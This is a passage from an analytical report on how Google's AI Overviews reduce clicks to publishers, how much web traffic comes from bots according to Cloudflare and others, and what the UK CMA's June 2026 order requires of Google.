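The article effect accounts for some articles always being more popular than others in each language. The month effect accounts for anything that changed search traffic in both languages at once. After these adjustments, β measures the extra change in English after AI Overviews arrived. Compared with German, β is −0.0561, a fall of 5.45%. Compared with French, the fall is 4.82%. The 95% ranges, calculated from the standard errors, are about 3.3% to 7.6% for the German comparison and 2.2% to 7.3% for the French.

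These falls are much smaller than 38%, but the Wikipedia figures are averages over all visits from search engines, including those by readers outside the US and from searches without a summary. The 38% applies only to searches that trigger a summary. If only US readers had been affected, their visits would have fallen by about 13%. That estimate is probably too high, because Google extended AI Overviews to the UK and India in August 2024.

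The Wikipedia result depends on the languages having otherwise followed the same trend. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the result would become uncertain if the trends diverged by about 40% of the largest divergence seen before the launch for German, or 35% for French, which is not a wide margin. A comparison with Japanese gives a fall of 16.5%, and *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 15% from the same research. The fall looks fairly secure, but its size has varied with the data and the comparison.

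Zhang and colleagues found a gain in commenting on the discussion site Reddit. They studied 105,012 Reddit communities between January 2024 and July 2025, using sexually explicit communities as the comparison group because Google's rules keep these out of AI Overviews but not out of ordinary results. After AI Overviews expanded internationally in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting by 12.4%, relative to the explicit ones.

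Their explanation is that a summary can supply a fact but can't replace reading about someone's experience. A reader who wants the capital of France needs only the summary, but one who wants to know what living in Paris is like may see a Reddit thread cited and go and read it. The gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities based on experience as in those based on facts. The experience-based communities lost most of this advantage after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions.

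The study counts comments instead of visits, and it assumes that explicit and ordinary communities would otherwise have grown at the same pace. Reddit is also unusual because, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out, it has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is among the sources AI Overviews cite most. But Wikipedia is also among the most cited and still lost visits, so being cited often doesn't seem to be enough to prevent losses. The lentil recipe is more like a Wikipedia article than a Reddit thread, at least if readers visit it for the cooking time.

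### Publishers' own figures, and other causes

Publishers' traffic records can show that visits fell, but they rarely show why. Digital Content Next, a trade body whose members include the New York Times and Condé Nast, reported that Google search referrals to 19 members fell by a median of 10% year on year in May and June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. Similarweb estimated that human visits from search across the web fell by about 15% worldwide in the year to June 2025, a figure first reported in The Economist and cited by 9to5Google. SparkToro reports that in later Ahrefs data covering more than 75,000 sites, Google's share of traffic fell by 8 percentage points, or about 22%, between June 2025 and May 2026. A share can also fall because other sources of traffic grow, so the sites didn't necessarily lose 22% of their visits from Google.

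Some of the largest drops in publishers' traffic began too early for AI Overviews to be the whole cause. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews existed for only the last of those three years. Search Engine Journal reports that referrals from Google Discover fell by 21% across more than 2,500 publisher sites. AI Overviews, which appear above search results, can't directly explain that decline, because Discover is a feed of recommended articles that requires no search.

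*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) examines when news publishers' traffic changed. Before AI Overviews launched in May 2024, visits from people who went straight to a news site fell moderately, while visits from search held steady. People were therefore already turning to these sites less often, perhaps because they were less interested in news. Both kinds of visits fell after the launch. But Google also made a major change to its ranking systems in August 2024, and traffic totals alone can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of AI Overviews.

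Chatbots may also reduce visits to publishers' sites. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Padilla and others in which people who started using chatbots made about 20% fewer searches, and the loss of visits was concentrated among smaller websites. People who ask ChatGPT a question instead of searching Google don't see AI Overviews, so this loss would continue even if Google removed them all.

The experiment by Agarwal and Sen avoids these difficulties, because both groups searched in the same weeks, with the same rankings, and could use the same chatbots. It is the best evidence that AI Overviews themselves reduce visits. But a publisher that has lost half its search traffic can't tell from it how much of the loss AI Overviews caused.

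The CMA, the UK regulator, based its order on concerns that publishers had too little choice over the use of their content in AI, too little information about that use, and poor attribution. These concerns would justify some action even if visits had not fallen, so the CMA's case didn't require a precise answer about the effect on visits. The CMA does expect the order to help publishers keep the web traffic they need to earn money, and it plans to check whether the order delivers this and the other expected benefits.

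### A calculation of the overall loss

To estimate the effect on all clicks from Google, one can multiply the share of searches that show a summary by the fall in clicks on those searches. With the figures from the experiment:

```
0.42 × 0.38 = 0.16
```

By this estimate, AI Overviews reduce clicks to websites by about 16%. It assumes that searches with summaries would have produced as many clicks as other searches if the summaries hadn't appeared, which was roughly true in the experiment. It also assumes that people search as often as before.

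As a check, Agarwal and Sen's totals can be compared across all searches. The control group made 0.52 outside clicks per search, 19% fewer than the 0.64 in the group with hidden summaries. Some of that difference comes from searches that triggered no summary, where the extension did nothing, so chance probably accounts for most of the extra three percentage points.

Both inputs are uncertain, and the first, the share of searches with summaries, has changed quickly. Pew found summaries on 18% of searches in March 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the share was about 43% according to Similarweb and 48% according to Semrush, another marketing-data company. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Ahrefs found them on 78% of the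 results pages it collected for search terms that contained no brand name. The table shows the overall loss for these shares, with columns for the fall from the experiment, roughly half that fall, and the 58% that Ahrefs reports.

| Share of searches with a summary | Clicks fall by 20% | Clicks fall by 38% | Clicks fall by 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 42% | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| 48% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
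| 78% | 16% | 30% | 45% |

If summaries appear on 42% of searches and reduce clicks on those searches by 38%, raising either figure by ten percentage points adds about four points to the overall loss.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for the web as a whole. Ahrefs counts results pages it has collected, so its figure may not match what people see in their own searches. Google has also begun to show summaries for searches where they may do less harm. Ahrefs found AI Overviews for 5 of 98 searches for a well-known brand's name on 1 July 2026, and for 63 of 100 on 30 September. Many people who type a brand's name want that company's website, and the experiment found no clear effect on searches for a particular site.

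The average can be far too high or far too low for an individual publisher. If 90% of the searches that used to lead people to the food blog now show a summary, and a summary reduces clicks by 38%, the blog would lose about a third of its visits from Google. A blog whose readers mostly search for it by name might lose almost none.

### Google's reply

When the Pew study appeared, a Google spokesperson said it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that didn't represent Search traffic, and that Google had not observed significant drops in aggregate web traffic, PPC Land reported. Google responded more fully two weeks later in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, where Reid (2025) writes that people are happier with Search and use it more than ever, and that total clicks on ordinary results have been "relatively stable year-over-year".

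Reid also argues that the clicks have improved. She accepts that some people will get what they need from an AI answer and not click, as they already did with sports scores. For many other questions, she says, the answer gives people a general picture and they click to learn more, which makes those clicks more valuable, in a passage quoted by Engadget. *Google told to 'stop the BS'* (Tobitt, 2025) reports her claim that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier. Reid has since said that AI Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page, gets a fact and leaves. She repeated this on a Bloomberg podcast in 2026, Search Engine Journal reported.

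The claim about total clicks could be true even if AI Overviews reduce clicks per search by 16%, because about 19% more searches would make up the difference. Websites would still have received more visits without the summaries. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in how often people searched, but they followed people for only two weeks, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase.

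Total traffic can also stay stable while visits shift from some websites to others. Search specialists told Tobitt that any growth had gone largely to big sites such as Reddit and Google's own YouTube. Search Engine Roundtable also noted that AI Overviews had already been running in the US for over a year when Reid wrote, so her comparison with the previous year leaves out any change that followed their launch.

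The claim about quality is easier to test, and the experiment provides evidence against it. If summaries mostly removed bounce clicks, hiding the summaries should have brought back many short, careless visits. For the revised paper, Agarwal and Sen measured how often people went back to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything further, and how long they stayed. PPC Land reports that none of these differed meaningfully between the groups. By these measures, the visits that summaries prevented seem to have been about as good as the rest, though the measures don't show whether a visitor later bought a subscription.

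Google has not published the data needed to check either claim. Reid's post included no chart or Search Console totals, and Google's newer report for site owners shows how often their links appear in AI answers but not how many people click them. Google is right that the outside studies use limited samples, but only Google could replace them with complete figures.

### Pages crawled per visit sent

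Publishers and Cloudflare often express the same complaint as a crawl-to-referral ratio, which is the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch from a group of websites divided by the number of visits the company sends those sites. If Googlebot fetches 1,000 pages from the food blog in a month and Google sends it 200 readers, the ratio is 5 to 1.

Cloudflare uses traffic data from the sites it serves to calculate how many pages a company crawls for each visit it sends to them. For July 2025 it put Google at about 5 pages per visit, Microsoft at 41, Perplexity at 195, OpenAI at about 1,100 and Anthropic at about 38,000. These ratios can change quickly. In January of that year, Anthropic's was about 287,000 and Google's was just under 4.

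By this measure, Google treats publishers far better than the AI companies do. But its ratio counts every visit from Google, most of which still come from ordinary links, and every page Googlebot fetches for any purpose, so it can't show how many pages Google fetches for AI answers alone or how many visits those answers send. The ratios for AI companies may also be too high, because visits from phone apps often carry no record of where they came from. And a company that crawls pages mainly for training wouldn't send many visitors in any case.

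A change in the ratio is also hard to interpret. If AI answers reduced the blog's 200 readers by 16%, its ratio would rise from 5 to about 6. It would rise by the same amount if the blog kept all its readers and Googlebot fetched 1,190 pages instead of 1,000. Google can also make heavy use of a page while the ratio stays low, because it can reuse its stored copy. The ratio fairly summarizes how unequal the exchange has become for some companies, but the click studies are a better guide to what publishers have lost.

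### From lost visits to lost revenue and less original work

For a site that lives on advertising, the loss of income follows fairly directly from the loss of visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that AI Overviews cost English Wikipedia about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so they worked out what those visits would be worth to a site that does. They assumed 5.22 advertising spaces on a page, of which the site fills 75% to 90%. Advertisers pay $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand advertisements shown, and the publisher keeps 70%. At the low end:

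```
5.22 × 0.75 × 0.70 × $3.28 = $8.99 per thousand page views
```

At the high end, the same calculation gives $30.81. The lost visits would then be worth between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month. A food blog that gets 50,000 visits a month from Google would lose 8,000 visits and between $72 and $246 in monthly income if that traffic fell by 16%.

This leaves out what a visit can lead to. Someone who comes for a lentil recipe may look at another recipe, and on Wikipedia about 40% of traffic is readers moving from one article to another. A visitor may also subscribe, or remember the site and return without Google's help. For this reason, Agarwal and Sen argue that paying publishers for each citation wouldn't fully replace the visits. Google's income seems less at risk, since hiding the summaries made no detectable difference to clicks on ads in its results.

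Lower income could eventually lead publishers to produce less original work, including the work Google's answers draw on. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe this as a possible feedback loop but say they haven't measured it. They cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience gives Wikipedia's volunteers, who earn nothing from visits, more reason to write. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which found that the number of questions fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. This shows that people can stop contributing to a public source when a machine answers them, though the cause in that case was a chatbot rather than AI answers in a search engine.

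The evidence from commercial publishers is mostly individual cases. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell, and that Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, citing the "decimation of search traffic". Both companies had reasons besides AI Overviews for losing search traffic.

Zhao and Berman found that between November 2022 and May 2024, before AI Overviews, news publishers didn't cut back on hiring editorial staff relative to other roles, and the editorial share of their new job advertisements rose. They also didn't publish text any faster. They did put more effort into features that a language model can't easily reproduce, with interactive elements on their pages increasing by 68% relative to retail websites. But these publishers hadn't yet experienced the later fall in search visits, so their behaviour is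 weak evidence of how they would respond to it. Zhang and colleagues, using Reddit data up to July 2025, found more comments but no clear change in the number of new posts.

Publishers might also keep producing original work but refuse to let AI systems use it. Agarwal and Sen warn that if many of the better publishers did this, AI answers could get worse.

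## How much web traffic is automated

Publishers that are losing readers still have to serve a growing number of page requests from bots (automated programs of any kind). On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that bots had passed human traffic online "for the first time in the Internet's history". Tom's Hardware reported the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% humans in *'Bots have now passed human traffic online,' Cloudflare boss laments*. Prince took the figure from Cloudflare Radar, the company's public dashboard of internet measurements. Many people have since misquoted it as the share of web traffic that comes from AI agents, but it includes all bots.

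### What the 57.5% counts

According to Cloudflare's *Glossary*, Radar's comparison of bots and people by default counts only requests for HTML, the document that makes up the page. It leaves out requests for images, scripts and fonts, and API calls, in which one program requests data from another.

The unit is therefore a page request, not a visitor, time spent or data transferred. If one person spends ten minutes on the food blogger's soup recipe and a crawler fetches fifty of the blog's pages in a few seconds, the crawler accounts for 50 of the 51 requests, or 98%. The count covers only sites on Cloudflare's network, about a fifth of the web. Digital Applied (2026) points out that the count excludes video streaming, email and gaming.

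Cloudflare can't see who is behind a request, so it gives each one a score based on how likely it is to be automated. According to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*, scores from 1 to 29 count as automated and scores from 30 to 99 count as human. Some mistakes are inevitable because an AI agent using an ordinary browser can look much like a person. Prince called the classification "a bit messy", as quoted in Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026).

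### Page requests and all requests

Bots make up a much smaller share of traffic when all HTTP requests are counted, not only those for HTML. This is probably because a browser loads dozens of files to display one page, while many crawlers take only the HTML. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Radar's data on all HTTP requests, of which bots made 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier.

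The HTML figure is arguably better for publishers, since it comes closer to the number of pages fetched, but it doesn't describe internet traffic as a whole. flyingpenguin's blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of ignoring the figure for all traffic on his own dashboard. "Lying" seems too strong, because Prince linked to the dashboard, as The Dallas Express' *Bots surpass human traffic online, Cloudflare CEO says* (2026) noted, and anyone could check it. Still, he told investors in August that over half the traffic crossing Cloudflare's network in the second quarter was not human, although the share for all requests that quarter was 33.2%.

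Mixing the two measures also makes the growth look much faster than it was. In *Cloudflare Day 2026* (2026), a transcript of the company's investor day, Prince describes bot traffic as "exploding". FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) contrasts June's 57.5% with a 30% share nine months earlier and asks whether bots will reach 90% next year. The 30% matches the figure for all requests, while the 57.5% covers HTML alone. Radar's chart had no filter for content types until 20 May 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026), which may have added to the confusion.

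On the HTML measure, bots were probably ahead well before June 2026. Cloudflare's annual review for 2025 divided HTML requests as follows, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*:

| Source of HTML requests, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| People | 43.5% |
| Automated systems unrelated to AI | 47.9% |
| Googlebot | 4.5% |
| Other AI bots | 4.2% |

The three automated groups total 56.6%, less than one percentage point below the figure Prince announced as a historic crossing. Cloudflare may have sorted requests slightly differently for the review, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But traffic from non-AI bots alone exceeded human traffic by as much as 25 percentage points at times in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025), and a small difference in method wouldn't explain a gap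 that large.

### What the bots are doing

The same table shows that about 85% of automated HTML requests in 2025 came from systems that Cloudflare didn't class as AI, including the scrapers and search indexers that have worked through the web for decades. Olson's column and Tech Times's headline were therefore wrong to credit the 57.5% to AI agents. Rynne Whitnah, a specialist quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*, thought non-AI systems made up much of the 2026 figure too, and called the change "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

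AI's share has very likely grown since. Search Engine Journal reported that the other AI bots' share of HTML requests ranged from 2.4% to 6.4% during 2025. Radar doesn't divide the 2026 figure by purpose, because it does so only for bots it can identify. Among "verified bots", whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed, search engine crawlers made 40% of requests in 2025, AI crawlers 20%, and bots that help sites improve their search rankings 13% (Cloudflare, 2025).

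Cloudflare also sorts AI crawling by the purpose each operator declares. According to TechnologyChecker, training made up 47.6% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026, and mixed-use crawlers such as Googlebot made up 38.9%. AI search accounted for 8.3%, and "user action", where a bot fetches a page in response to a user's request, accounted for 3.7%. These labels are not very stable. Cloudflare recently revised its records and moved about eight percentage points of August's crawling from search to training, although the crawlers' behavior had not changed.

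Cloudflare's 3.7% share for user action is the closest measure here of AI agent traffic, but it may be too low. Claude-User, which fetches pages for people using Anthropic's assistant, made 5.7% of verified-bot requests in September by itself, more than 40% as many as Googlebot. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Cloudflare counts some of this fetching in another category. Even so, agents seem to make up a small part of automated traffic.

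In the monthly figures for 2026, bots' share of all requests rises fairly steadily. Google's share of verified-bot requests includes requests from Googlebot and the company's other bots, such as the one that checks pages carrying Google's ads.

| Month, 2026 | Bots' share of all requests | Google's share of verified-bot requests |
|---|---|---|
| January | 29.6% | 37.3% |
| February | 31.7% | 35.1% |
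| March | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| April | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| May | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| June | 34.8% | 28.2% |
| July | 34.8% | 27.1% |
| August | 35.4% | 26.6% |
| September (provisional) | 36.2% | 27.3% |

September's figure may partly reflect a change in measurement. Bots' share averaged 35.2% through the 23rd, then jumped on the 24th and averaged 39.6% for the rest of the month. Because the jump came on the same date in the United States, Germany and Singapore, TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies requests. For HTML pages alone, bots made 60.5% of requests in early August, according to Radar data cited in The Stack's *AI is taking over the internet, Cloudflare's ready to cash in*.

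### Other companies' estimates

Imperva, a security company owned by Thales, put automated traffic at 51% in 2024 and again at roughly half in its 2026 report. Human Security, which protects companies against online fraud, has reported more than half by some measures. Neither figure confirms Cloudflare's 57.5%, because each company measures the traffic it defends, including login pages, checkouts and APIs, where bots that test stolen passwords or buy up stock concentrate. TechnologyChecker says both companies also count suspected automation more broadly.

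DataDome, another seller of bot protection, found that AI agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026 and that half of AI bot traffic came from Meta (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). On Radar, Meta made only 17% of verified-bot requests that quarter, behind Google. But Radar's total includes search crawlers and other bots unrelated to AI, so Meta's share of it is bound to be smaller.

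All these companies, including Cloudflare, sell bot protection, as does Akamai, a rival network company, so they gain customers when publishers worry about bots. Their counts may still be right, but they choose what to count and which number to headline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and sells no such product, reported in 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views. That is well below Cloudflare's figure for HTML, though Wikipedia has an unusually large human readership.

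### Why people's share can fall when nobody leaves

A falling human share doesn't show that people are using the web less. Before generative AI, bots made roughly 20% of traffic, according to The Dallas Express. Suppose people make 80 requests and bots make 20, and people's requests then stay at 80. For bots to reach 57.5% of the total:

```
bots / (80 + bots) = 0.575
bots = 80 × 0.575 / 0.425 = 108
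108 / 20 = 5.4
```

If human traffic stayed constant, bot traffic would have to grow about 5.4-fold for the human share to fall from 80% to 42.5%. The 20% starting figure for bots is rough and may not refer to HTML pages.

Human traffic has been growing. Cloudflare excludes bots when it measures the growth of internet traffic, and it found that traffic in 2025 peaked at 19% above its January level. Individual publishers may still have lost readers, but the share of traffic that comes from bots doesn't measure that.

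Agents can quickly raise the automated share of traffic because each task produces so many requests. In Prince's example, a person shopping for a camera might look at five sites, while an agent might visit 5,000. If one shopper in a thousand used such an agent, it would make as many visits as the other 999 people combined. The 5,000 figure is illustrative. Sandi Besen of IBM gives a more modest figure of about 20 searches for each question put to a research agent.

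### The thousandfold forecast

On a call with investors on 6 August 2026, Cloudflare forecast that non-human traffic could be as much as 1,000 times human traffic in five years if current trends continue. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) attributed the forecast to the finance chief, Thomas Seifert. Two transcripts, Earnings Whispers' *Cloudflare, Inc. Q2 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and Statementdog's *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), attribute it to Prince. He didn't expect human traffic to shrink, and he warned that he had been wrong at every point so far. In November 2025 he had expected bot traffic to overtake human traffic in the second half of 2027, and in March 2026 he had expected it in the first half of that year.

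Radar's published trends don't lead anywhere near 1,000. With bots at 60.5% of HTML requests, there were about 1.5 automated requests for each human one in August. To reach 1,000 in five years, that ratio would have to grow more than 3.6-fold every year. Extending the trends gives much lower results:

| Trend extended for five years | Automated requests per human request |
|---|---|
| All requests, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | about 2 |
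| All requests, January to September 2026 | about 5 |
| HTML requests, June to August 2026 | about 60 |

The last row rests on two readings two months apart, so it is little more than a guess.

The best argument for the forecast is that a small part of traffic can grow very fast without changing the total much. Cloudflare reported that AI "user action" crawling grew more than 15-fold in 2025. If agents now made one request for every hundred by people, even tenfold growth a year would bring them to 1,000 requests for each human one in five years. But growth from a tiny base rarely stays that fast. At DataDome's rate of 41.5% a quarter, or about fourfold a year, agents would reach about ten requests for each human one over the same period.

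Cost would probably slow the growth too. If human requests held steady, a ratio of 1,000 automated requests to one human request would mean nearly 400 times as many page requests as in August 2026. Prince accepts that somebody must pay for the bandwidth, the servers and the people who create the content. He proposes charging a fraction of a penny per request, and Cloudflare announced a payment service for agents, cloudflare.pay, in the week of the call. Many sites would rather refuse the traffic, and some already do. In the third quarter of 2026, 37% of crawler requests ended in an error, such as a refusal or a missing page, up from 14% a year earlier.

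### What automated traffic costs publishers

Bots can put more load on a website's servers than human readers do. Wikimedia found that bots caused about 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic but only 35% of its page views. A site can easily serve popular articles from copies stored near its readers, but crawlers also request old pages that hardly anyone opens, and the main servers have to supply those. Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images and other media rose by 50% from January 2024, an increase it blamed on scrapers collecting training data.

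Automated page loads also bring in no advertising income. "Bots don't click on ads," Prince told investors in June. If the food blog's server records 100,000 page requests in a month and 57.5% are automated, only 42,500 can earn anything. At the low estimate of $8.99 per thousand page views, the blog makes about $382, rather than the $899 it would make if every request came from a reader. The bots' requests would never have earned the difference, so the blogger loses money only through the extra server costs, or when a bot's visit replaces a reader's.

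Bots can also mislead a publisher about its audience. TechnologyChecker found that desktop computers made 60% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, but only 46% of those from people, because most bots present themselves as desktop browsers. Desktop's share of all requests had risen by 6.2 percentage points in a year, and people accounted for 2.2 of those points. A publisher that didn't filter out bots might redesign its site in response to a rise in desktop use that came mostly from bots.

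The burden of bot traffic varies a great deal between sites. Shopping sites received 26% of verified crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026, while news and media sites received 9%. Cloudflare's average could be far off for a given publisher, so a publisher needs its own server records to know what bots cost it.

### Googlebot's share

Googlebot made about 8% of automated HTML requests in 2025, so it can't be the main reason that bots outnumber people. It is still the busiest single bot that Cloudflare can identify, with over 28% of verified-bot requests in 2025 and 13.5% in September 2026. Its share could have fallen without Google crawling less, because other companies' bots have grown and Cloudflare seems to have added Claude-User to the verified list only in June, which lowered every other bot's share.

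Google's AI answers draw on copies of publishers' pages that it has already stored, so counting Googlebot's requests also can't measure how much Google uses those pages for AI. Google could double the number of AI Overviews it shows without adding to the bot traffic on any publisher's site.

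## The UK order, and the argument over separate crawlers

The CMA's order of 3 June 2026, the Publisher Conduct Requirement, gives publishers a choice about AI by restricting what Google can do with their pages after fetching them. Cloudflare and many publishers had asked the CMA to make Google use a separate crawler for AI instead. The CMA considered that proposal in January and again in June, and rejected it both times.

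### Strategic market status

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct there. Designation doesn't imply that the company has done anything wrong, whereas under ordinary competition law a regulator investigates a suspected abuse and acts if it finds one. To be designated, a company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, the CMA explains. Its turnover must also exceed £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, according to the CMA's *Introduction to the consultation*.

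The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. Over 200,000 British firms spent more than £10 billion on Google's search advertising in a year, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). News publishers also depend heavily on Google. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) set out a draft of the order on 28 January. It reports that Google Search and Discover account for 37% of online referrals to a group of news and press publishers, more than all other outside sources combined.

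The consultation also mentions a randomised experiment that Google ran on its own users. Like Agarwal and Sen's study, it measured how much AI Overviews reduce clicks to publishers' sites on searches that trigger one. The CMA reports that clicks fell but redacts the percentage, so publishers don't know how large the drop was.

The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant or Vertex AI. The order still extends to them, because Google supplies them with pages it collected for Search. The Act lets the CMA stop a designated company from pushing its customers to use one of its products alongside another. The CMA applies this power to publishers, who couldn't appear in Google Search without also supplying content to Google's AI.

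### What Google has to do

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out the order in two and a half pages. The order gives food bloggers the same rights as the BBC.

| Subject | Google's duty |
|---|---|
| Training | Let publishers withhold pages from the training of models behind AI answers and behind products such as Gemini |
| Grounding | Let publishers withhold pages from grounding in the same products; in Search, by directory and by single page |
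| Circumvention | Not try to get round a refusal by acquiring the pages from another source |
| Explanations | Publish clear information on how it uses pages for training and grounding, and on what each control covers |
| Engagement data | Give publishers clear and detailed figures on how people engage with their pages in AI answers |
| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit pages clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach them |
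| Penalties | Not penalise a publisher for using the controls, for example by ranking it lower |

These duties took effect on 3 December 2026, except that Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer control over individual pages. The order runs until 10 October 2030, when the designation ends, unless the CMA changes or revokes it sooner.

Directory-level control lets a blogger who keeps recipes and travel essays in separate folders withhold all the recipes from AI answers and leave the essays in. Page-level control lets the blogger withhold a single recipe. The CMA expects publishers to want page-level control for pages that lose most of their clicks to a summary, or where a mistake in an AI answer would do the most harm to their reputation.

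The duties apply to what Google shows people in the UK, wherever the publisher is. A Canadian blogger can use the order to keep a recipe out of an AI answer shown in Leeds, but not one shown in Toronto. The CMA chose this scope so that every publisher competing for British readers would have the same options. Google may apply the changes more broadly, and it has since opened its opt-out setting to sites worldwide.

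The CMA expects Google to report how often a publisher's pages appear in AI answers, how many people click on them, and the resulting click rate, all separately from ordinary search results. Google's report for site owners shows appearances but not clicks, so it would not meet that expectation. Google should also label each visit so that the publisher can tell whether it came from an AI answer. A publisher could then check Liz Reid's claim about higher-quality clicks by comparing visitors from AI answers with other visitors on how long they stay and how many subscribe.

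The attribution duty is looser. Google need only take "reasonable steps", and the order allows for user experience, page design and the diversity of sources. It would be hard to show that a particular layout breaks such a rule.

### Changes from the January draft

The January draft let publishers refuse the use of their pages for grounding AI answers, but not for training the models that generate them. Google defended this limit, telling the CMA that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not what to display, and so doesn't produce a substitute for a publisher's website. Publishers replied that if they refused grounding, Google could fine-tune its models on the same pages instead. The CMA agreed that this was a risk and added training, including fine-tuning, to the final order. It also thought publishers would bargain better if they could refuse every valuable use of their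 pages.

According to the CMA's notes on the order, Google does not have to remove a publisher's pages from a model if it trained the model on them before the publisher opted out.

The training control may also have a gap. Google's assurance that it can keep withheld pages out of fine-tuning applies only to models it uses exclusively to write AI answers, so a model that also ranked pages would not be covered. The order covers "the models used to generate responses" and does not limit this to models with no other use. If Google relied on shared models, the CMA would have to decide which reading applied.

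The CMA moved page-by-page control from the draft's explanatory notes into the order. Google objected that it would have to recrawl pages repeatedly to keep up with publishers' choices. The CMA had seen no evidence of this, and Google already offers page-by-page tags such as nosnippet. The CMA did give Google three extra months. Google also warned that the work would be damaging if the industry settled on a different standard, and the CMA agreed to consider changing the rule if one emerged.

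The draft also prohibited ranking signals designed to push down publishers that opted out. The final order prohibits penalising these publishers by any means, partly because they might fear that Google would lower their ranking in other countries for using the control in the UK. But both versions concern deliberate action by Google. In January the CMA accepted that Google might not be able to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. Google gave the example of a publisher that leaves AI Overviews, which then has fewer chances to attract clicks and may lose traffic as a result.

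Google won some changes too. It no longer has to publish figures on how accurate its AI answers are, because the CMA agreed that this could put it at a disadvantage to competitors that disclosed nothing. The CMA also dropped the expectation that Google would give readers access to every page that makes a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google had argued that it couldn't easily identify those pages and might show dozens of irrelevant sources.

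### What publishers asked for and didn't get

Publishers mostly reacted to the January draft by asking for more. They got control by page and control over fine-tuning, but the CMA turned down several other requests:

- **Separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode.** Some publishers feel they have to appear in AI Overviews, which are at the top of the results, but would like to leave AI Mode. The CMA thought this could work but would make the controls more complicated, and it saw no evidence that publishers needed it.
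- **Separate figures for each feature.** Google said people increasingly move between AI Overviews and AI Mode as if they were one product. The CMA settled for combined figures.
- **Separate choices for training and grounding outside Search.** Google called this free-riding, because a publisher could keep the traffic from grounding while refusing the training that makes the product possible.
- **A ban on open-source datasets.** Google may still use withheld pages that it finds in public collections of web content. The Financial Times, the Guardian's owner and others warned that this could let it ignore their refusals.
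- **A complaints procedure for wrong attribution.** The CMA thought Google might have to deal with complaints about a large part of an index of several billion websites.
- **Permission in advance.** DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and others wanted Google to ask before using their work for AI. The CMA left that to the government's separate work on copyright.

The CMA did not require Google to split Google-Extended into separate controls, so a blogger who uses it to refuse training for AI answers also has to give up grounding in the Gemini apps.

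The largest unmet request was for payment. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms between Google and publishers. Other respondents doubted that publishers could realistically leave AI Overviews, given how prominent the overviews are. The CMA replied that the order would improve publishers' bargaining position and that it would watch whether they secured fair payment. It promised further measures on a "fair exchange of value" only "if needed".

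The CMA's reasoning suggests that one publisher acting alone will have little to bargain with. When it considered whether opt-outs might make AI answers worse, the CMA was reassured by the size of Google's index, which contains plenty of other pages to draw on. For the same reason, Google can do without one blogger's lentil soup recipe. A newspaper with an exclusive story has more leverage, and so would many publishers that withdrew together.

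Some critics thought the draft too weak, but the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, warned the CMA that it would hold Google to stricter rules than other AI developers. Google would need publishers' effective consent for grounding, while the others would only have to follow general copyright law.

### Checks and fines

The CMA expected a plan from Google within a month of the order. Google must then report every six months for the first year, and annually after that if the CMA is generally satisfied. In each report, Google must explain what it did to make sure the controls work and how it avoided getting withheld pages from elsewhere, and include data on how many publishers use each control. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a version without the confidential parts.

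Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start, to give them a baseline they could trust. The CMA had proposed one, and Google called it inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA dropped the audit in its final decision but kept the power to commission an outside expert later. It can also demand documents and open an investigation. The Act allows a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking a conduct requirement without a reasonable excuse.

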